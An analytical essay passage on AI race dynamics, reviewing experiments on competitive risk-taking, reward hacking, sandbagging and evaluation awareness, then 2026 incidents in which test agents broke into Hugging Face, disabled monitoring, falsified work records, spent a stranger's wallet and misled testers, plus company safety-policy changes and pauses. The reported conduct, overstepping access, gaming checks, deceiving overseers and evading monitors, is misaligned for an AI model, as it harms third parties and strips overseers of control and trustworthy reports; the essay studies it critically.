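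A setback in this game wiped out only the winner's earnings, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a disaster ruins every team. The experiment therefore left out the hazard externality, which is a large part of the case for step 2. The data don't show whether people would take more or fewer risks if the danger were shared. They might take more, because holding back alone would protect them less, or fewer, because most people would rather not ruin a bystander.

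Every player also had a rival. Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so they couldn't measure how many Unsafe choices the competition caused. They found modest evidence that one company's shortcut encourages another to take one. The pattern is also hopeful, because players were more careful when their rival had just been careful.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The models differed from one another far more than any of them differed from a typical person. Over the first five rounds, they chose Unsafe this often:

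| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The average hides how much Claude Opus 5's choices depended on the risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, though people had hardly reacted to the difference. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while Opus 5 showed only two, both of which began with each side choosing Safe. Companies that all took advice from the same model might therefore behave much more uniformly than companies run by people, which could be good or bad depending on the model.

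Instructions affected the models' choices more than anything else. Pham and colleagues told some models that the company's executive was very cautious and others that the executive loved risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no connection with their choices. So if developers let an AI system decide how fast to go, its decision would depend heavily on how they had described themselves to it, and competitive pressure could influence the decision through that description.

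The models may not have understood the game, however. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension mainly on an eighth, much smaller model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The larger models may well do better, but without the same test nobody can tell whether the risk or the wording led them to choose Safe.

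### Role-played races and nuclear crises

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as the leaders of governments and AI companies over several imagined years. The game's facilitators reported that races tended to be destabilising, and that players often negotiated international agreements, which then proved hard to keep intact.

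The sessions allowed for bargaining, theft and sudden crises, which the two-company game left out. But the evidence consists of the facilitators' impressions, there was no comparison group, and people already concerned about AI races wrote the rules. The sessions are therefore much more useful for identifying what might happen in a race than for estimating how likely it is.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated crises between two nuclear powers, with a language model leading each side. Three models played 21 games. In each turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

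The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 64 to 86 percent of their games. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down a quarter of the time. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one of them. Payne had built accidents into the simulation, which occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme action, and an accident changed it to all-out war. An unintended war could begin in a similar way between states that had already escalated so far that one mistake could start it.

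GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without one. This result is the most relevant to a race because a government that believes its rival is months from superintelligence also faces a deadline of sorts. However, Payne's scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without, so something else in them may have mattered.

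*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations and asked for one recommendation for each. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. The model that chose nuclear use most often did so in 1.9 percent of its answers.

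Some of the difference from Payne's results comes from the length of his games. They lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 percent chance of nuclear use in each turn would lead to it in more than a quarter of such games. The rest probably comes from having an opponent who retaliates and from the stories the models were given. For example, Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so a model that played that leader erratically was partly following the briefing.

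Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, reordering the possible answers each time. A model's five answers all matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For three of the eight models, nuclear choices became more common when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option. This inconsistency is worrying in a military adviser, and it makes calling a model a hawk or a dove based on a few games misleading.

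As long as states keep their promises to leave nuclear launches to people, these experiments are mainly relevant to the advice AI systems might give. Bad advice could still matter in the kind of crisis Rendall and colleagues describe, particularly if leaders had only a few minutes to consider it. But neither study had people play the same scenarios, so neither shows that human advisers would have been calmer.

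### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training AI to compete makes it less honest. (Moloch is a nickname, taken from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) They used two small language models, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about the news. The training worked like this:

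1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story.
2. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, commented on the messages and voted for one.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
4. A further model checked the results for false or harmful content.

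The table gives the results for the second version. The wins are against the same model before training, so 50 percent would mean no improvement. The other columns give the share of messages that contained misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Contests won | False before | False after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
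| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods increased in five of the six rows, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where falsehoods decreased. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although that was not in the product description. The study's best-known figure, a 189 percent rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's social media posts. That is a real deterioration, but more than 95 percent of the posts still contained no disinformation.

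Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better. This suggests that some of the damage may have come from the training itself rather than from what it takes to win. A comparison with models trained the same way on messages picked at random would help settle this.

Rival companies weren't really needed to produce the results that El and Zou present as a race to the bottom. A monopolist that wanted to sell more phone chargers could train its system in the same way. The experiment supports Christiano's point that a system trained on a measurable target, such as sales, may drift away from what people wanted. Competition makes that worse if it gives companies a stronger reason to train on such targets or less time to check the results, but El and Zou didn't test either possibility.

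The study's results also fall far short of loss of control. The models wrote what their training had rewarded, and a company that noticed the false claims could retrain them.

### When cheating spreads

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to step 3 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. Developers often train a model by rewarding it for completing programming tasks, but the model can sometimes earn the reward by fooling the automatic check instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. The experimenters gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks where the tricks worked.

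The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for safety research, it tried to undermine the work 12 percent of the time. When they told it during training that exploiting the checks was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The researchers favour the explanation that a model that cheats against its instructions learns something more general about what kind of system it is.

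A developer hurrying to win a race might leave faulty checks in place. But this fix took little effort, so the developer would have little reason to skip it once somebody had discovered it. The greater danger comes from similar problems that nobody has found yet.

### Does the model know it is a test?

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies covert behaviour, meaning that a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published the study in September 2025. In one test, a model came across a document saying that the company wouldn't release a model that scored too well on chemistry questions. It then got several questions wrong on purpose.

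The researchers tried to train this behaviour out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, by teaching them written principles against deception and having them reason about the principles before acting. In 26 kinds of test that hadn't been part of the training, the rate of covert behaviour fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

After the training that reduced covert behaviour thirtyfold, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be taking part in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning to strengthen the suspicion, covert behaviour became less common, and when they weakened the suspicion, it became more common. Some of the reduction may therefore have occurred because the models suspected a test, not because they had become more honest, though nobody knows how much.

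*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well several models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A developer in a hurry may do little to make tests harder to recognize, since more realistic tests take longer to build.

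### Do the experimenters get what they ask for?

Critics think many of these experiments encourage the behaviour they find. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers badly wanted a positive result, relied on striking anecdotes and read human meanings into ambiguous gestures. Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in studies that quote an alarming line of a model's reasoning without measuring how often such lines appear or how the model behaves in a comparable situation with no temptation.

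The criticism is strong against the more vivid parts of Payne's account, which portrays the models as personalities on the basis of a few games each. It is weaker against El and Zou, who compared each model with its own earlier version and counted the results. In the Anthropic study, the experimenters supplied the tricks and chose tasks where they worked, so the study is weak evidence of how often a model would start cheating by itself. But they didn't supply the model's attempts to undermine safety research, which are the important finding.

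Artificial tests can exaggerate the danger or understate it. A model that recognises an implausible story may play along with it, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, as the Apollo and OpenAI results suggest. These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way, so a good experiment needs to vary how realistic the situation looks and check whether the model behaves better or worse.

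Some defenders of these tests compare them with crash tests. A car maker that drives a car into a wall isn't predicting how often customers will do so. The comparison seems a fair defence of a study that claims only that a model can behave badly under pressure, but it doesn't justify using a rate from such a study as the chance of misbehaviour in normal use.

### From the laboratory to a real company

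A volunteer who risks a £2 prize is a poor stand-in for the head of an AI company. Company leaders have far more at stake, but they also have safety staff, lawyers, regulators and reputations, and they can call their rivals. These differences could make them more careful than the volunteers, or less careful if investors are impatient. Company leaders may still respond in the same ways as volunteers, such as by matching a rival's risk, since that doesn't obviously depend on the size of the prize, but probably not at the same rate.

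Findings about AI models go out of date quickly. Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert behaviour thirtyfold with a single round of training, so a figure measured on one model is weak evidence about its successor. The Qwen and Llama models that El and Zou used were small even by 2025 standards. A more capable system might understand better what its developers want, but it might also be better at recognising a test.

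None of these experiments tests the link between step 2 and step 3. Domingos and Han put people under competitive pressure, but the "Unsafe" option was only a label, and choosing it didn't produce an AI system. MacDiarmid and colleagues produced a misbehaving system in an experiment that had no competitors. A more direct test would give some teams of engineers a rival and a deadline, let other teams take their time, and compare the systems they built. This would be expensive but possible.

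Rare failures are the hardest to rule out in a laboratory. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures per million uses. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure, and the system would have to behave during those tests as it does in real use.

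## Incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack, about 700 of the agents took part in breaking into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts shared AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a separate account, based on six days spent examining the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

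### What the agents were asked to do, and what they did

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw, and no other method, to retrieve a secret string of characters called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to find out the most the models could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

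Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck on these 198 began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

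On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them for the other agents. The next day hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, copied four private code repositories, and took passwords and some internal data. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access to several of the company's systems. They also altered some private code, but the change never reached the live service.

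### Why they attacked

OpenAI describes the attack as cheating, in which the agents went looking for the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had a different motive, because they had worked out within hours how to calculate the flags and already had the answers. The agents believed that a second program would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had got its flag by the wrong method, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's files how to fool it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the scoring worked.

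OpenAI wasn't running any such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had, so they didn't need the attack even to cheat.

Many agents recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one refused to take part for that reason. Another kept using stolen access but chose not to restart or delete the company's machines. Such hesitation rarely made much difference, and over 90 percent of the agents already active on the message board joined in.

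The attack is a much better example of instrumental convergence than the hide-and-seek experiment Carlsmith describes. The agents were trying to pass a test, and pursued passwords, computers and internet access because these seemed useful for that. They also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, which made many copies together more dangerous than the same number of agents working alone. Carlsmith's list also includes self-preservation, but the agents showed little attachment to it. Several accepted experiments that could crash them permanently, to get information for the others.

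It is still unclear how typical this behaviour is. OpenAI had trained the main model to keep trying, given it hacking tasks and removed safeguards. The model's training had also sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent meant to recreate a hidden program got the reward by finding the original and copying it. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software it supplies to customers make attacks of this kind more than 100 times rarer.

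The numbers also make the findings about motives look more certain than they are. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long records, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to do much of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several warnings before July. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to the same kind of activity, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the software service. Staff rebuilt it after finding that agents had taken administrator control, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

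The attack had mostly died down before Hugging Face ended it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, without knowing whose agents they were, and reported the break-in to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

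Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data. After agents set off an alarm by attacking OpenAI's own systems, the two companies compared their findings on 20 July and realised that they were probably investigating the same agents. This was nine days after the break-in began.

Nobody intended the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. It is harder to say whether competition contributed. OpenAI blames the impossible tasks, the model's persistence and the messages between agents, and doesn't mention commercial pressure. That is weak evidence that there was none, since few companies would volunteer that they had rushed. OpenAI resumed the tests soon after finding the agents in control of a server, which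 looks hasty, but a company with no rivals might have done the same if it thought it had fixed the problem. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how OpenAI made these decisions. There is good evidence that barriers were weak and warnings were missed, but none so far that the race caused these failures.

### Other cases

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that people had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. It found a fourth case of unauthorised access in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

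That summer, test agents at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). In one test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was told to break into a simulated computer network. When its first attempts failed, it invented several identities and used them to press a real person to approve malicious code. Anthropic later found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from this attack, even by telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face had considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but held back over ethical concerns.

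By October OpenAI had published a list of 19 incidents, most of them from May and June. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four that OpenAI added that month. In one, a model found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a task, reasoning that the owner had probably abandoned it. In another, a model looking for public information got into an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of private data and didn't tell its testers. In a third, a model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. The AI system grading that task marked some of the answers as correct and didn't consistently flag how the model had got them. Grading like this can lead training to reward unauthorised access.

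An agent also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Agents made crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Canada's national archive. Transluce, the research group that found these attempts, thought they resembled the work of OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently link them.

Many of these incidents took months to come to light:

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
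|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Spending from the cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI found it in September |
| Access to the Medicare portal | June | Noticed in August; the government heard in September |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July |
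| Attempts on the Canadian archive | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce reported them on 28 September |

There is no sign that anyone intended these incidents or that rushing to beat competitors caused them. The documented cause of Anthropic's first three break-ins is a badly configured test.

The total number of incidents is uncertain. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that AI companies and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which could be trivial. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). Inc. Russia reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of knowing about the dangers and failing to isolate its experimental systems properly. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and argues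 that every major developer faces such risks. If the case goes to trial, the evidence might show whether commercial pressure affected OpenAI's decisions.

### Why not just switch it off?

These incidents partly support a common objection to fears about loss of control, which is that people can switch off an AI system that misbehaves. Hugging Face locked the agents out without knowing where they came from, and OpenAI then shut down the models involved. The agents also weren't fighting their operators. They put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their work, but as far as the investigators could tell, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

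However, a switch is useful only if somebody notices the problem, is willing to stop the system, and can reach every copy of it.

The main failure in 2026 was not noticing what the agents were doing, and it may be fixable. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a serious warning, and to pause the work if they can't rule out danger within another 30 minutes. The agents needed most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a response within an hour would have prevented much of the damage.

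But this works only while the monitoring does. On 19 July, staff began stopping the test more than five hours after the alarm. During that time, agents got hold of hundreds of stored passwords and keys, including some for OpenAI's own security-monitoring tool. Then in October, one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing something else, and another removed a monitor and falsely told the user that it hadn't. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes both as cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission. That makes them less sinister, but staff still get no warning from an alarm that an agent switches off by mistake.

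A race matters most for a company's willingness to stop, because stopping sets a company back further when its rivals keep going. Grace argued that dangerous systems would probably cause small troubles before large ones, and that people would notice. The agents caused small troubles in May and June, and some people at OpenAI noticed, but the testing continued. OpenAI did pause training and shelve a planned release later in the year, and it could give up this research model fairly easily because only a few of its staff used it. The software that runs the companies and banks in Critch's story would be much harder to switch off, since people would depend on it for food and wages.

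The last condition is harder to meet when there are many copies. Suppose a shutdown has a 99.9 percent chance of reaching each copy, independently of the others. With 1,200 copies, the chance of reaching all of them is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, about 30 percent. OpenAI had an easier job because the models ran on its own computers, where it could stop many agents at once. But after staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything using that family of models, they found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

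Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. A more capable system might leave a working copy of itself on somebody else's computers. OpenAI didn't report any attempt by the agents to do this.

The objection therefore gives good reason to think that people can control today's agents, as long as they watch them closely and act on warnings. It would not hold for a system that could hide until it had copies of itself beyond people's reach.

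### How far this is from extinction

None of these incidents came close to threatening human survival. The known damage was stolen data, misused accounts, some stolen money and a lot of repair work. None would count as loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because people had a clear way to regain control and used it.

To threaten everyone, AI systems would have to keep themselves supplied with electricity and computers while governments and companies tried hard to stop them. They would also need a way to kill people all over the world, including in remote places. The agents of 2026 did none of this. Their actions are evidence that AI systems can break out of a test, work together and do serious damage before their developer notices, which makes step 3 somewhat more plausible. They provide no evidence about step 4, because breaking into a company's servers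 has almost nothing in common with killing eight billion people.

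## How companies and governments have acted under competition

It is unclear from the incidents of 2026 whether commercial pressure had made any developer careless. But in February of that year, Anthropic had already given competition as a reason for removing a promise from its safety policy to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

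The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules first published in September 2023. The rules set out which safeguards the company would need at each level of dangerous capability. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outstrip safety procedures.

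The word "implicitly" left some room for argument, but many people took the promise as binding. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe it as a commitment to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the total danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise because it expected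 careless rivals.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three that depend on its competitors:

- If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
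- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

The first two promises resemble the strategies that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which each firm holds back as long as the other does. But the promises' conditions are hard to meet. The first requires a clear lead, and according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A single careless or secretive competitor is enough to cancel the second. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix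 of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic told Business Insider that easing its AI safety restrictions reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, gave a similar account of its motives, writing that the company believes nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves", according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*.

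Competition is also a convenient explanation for Anthropic, because it puts part of the blame on rivals. Anthropic gave other reasons too, saying that it had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid and couldn't yet specify which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls competitive pressure an oversimplified but not wrong explanation of the change, which seems fair. The change is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment. It is weaker evidence about safeguards themselves, since a company can drop a promise to pause and still be careful.

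### Conditional safeguards and shorter tests elsewhere

Other developers had put similar conditions in their policies earlier. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules, that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures it described might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

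These clauses make sense for each company individually, because withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm when it is already available elsewhere. But when several companies have such clauses, one company's carelessness can allow the others to be careless too. OpenAI's conditions would limit this if the company applied them strictly, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had done so.

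In April 2025, people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that staff and outside groups had only days to safety-test new models, down from months. They blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep up with rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. These accounts could both be true, because automated tests can cover more in less time, but some problems take people a long time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

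The report's sources were anonymous, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare the old tests with the new ones. The report is still more relevant to step 2 than a change in written policy, because it is about what a company did.

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, before listing its shares. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The warning confirms that the incentive to cut corners described in the models exists, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had cut any, because companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

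### Pauses and cancelled releases

In 2026 the same two companies also held back several times while their rivals kept going:

| When | Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | Its Mythos model | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training exercises | Several weeks |
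| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, with a successor in November |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it slowed down in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. The company then resumed training under tighter controls and launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

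The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It followed a research model's use of a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

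OpenAI also abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI's own explanation was milder: the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Abandoning the model was a sacrifice, because OpenAI had been releasing models rapidly and this one was expected to be a major improvement.

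But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. This fits Grace's argument that customers prefer obedient systems, and the record of aviation, where companies fix failures that passengers would notice. It is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that pleased every customer but had a flaw only the company's researchers could see.

Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some training exercises. Its later decision to delay its next model is the better test of whether a company will hold back under competition, because no accident forced it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic moved the start of the model's main training from November to January, and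 will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and other work, and was moving over 100 more.

In February, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind seemed to think no company could slow down without help from regulators. By November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic had slowed down without that help. Dropping the promise was a poor predictor of what the company did that year.

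There are reasons not to make too much of these delays. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and can't check the new one. It says the delay was probably real, though, because Anthropic also disclosed it in the prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic was also still selling new products. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and only then paused general releases of newer frontier models while it improved its detection of misuse.

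Rivals didn't visibly wait either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, although it must have trained at least some of them before anyone else paused. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's listing, and advertised that the model had beaten Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the two companies as competing fiercely for business customers.

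Competition may explain why the pauses were short, but nobody has shown this. OpenAI might have stopped for only 11 days because it feared falling behind, or because 11 days were enough to make the repairs. The pauses do show that developers can sometimes resist the pressure to race. They have stopped for days or weeks, and Anthropic held back one model for months, when they could see a specific problem or had a large enough lead to give some of it up.

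### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,000 technology workers, including Amodei, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Prothom Alo reports that it asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI. This is an unusual request for the head of a company to make about his own product, but the models would predict it from a player who would accept a limit on everyone and doesn't want to stop alone.

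Amodei set out a fuller plan in September. A slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, argued Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Now they can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. The plan has three steps:

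1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. It couldn't simply arrange the second with its rivals, because competition law often forbids companies from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei therefore wants government support.

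OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address the danger inside the companies, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

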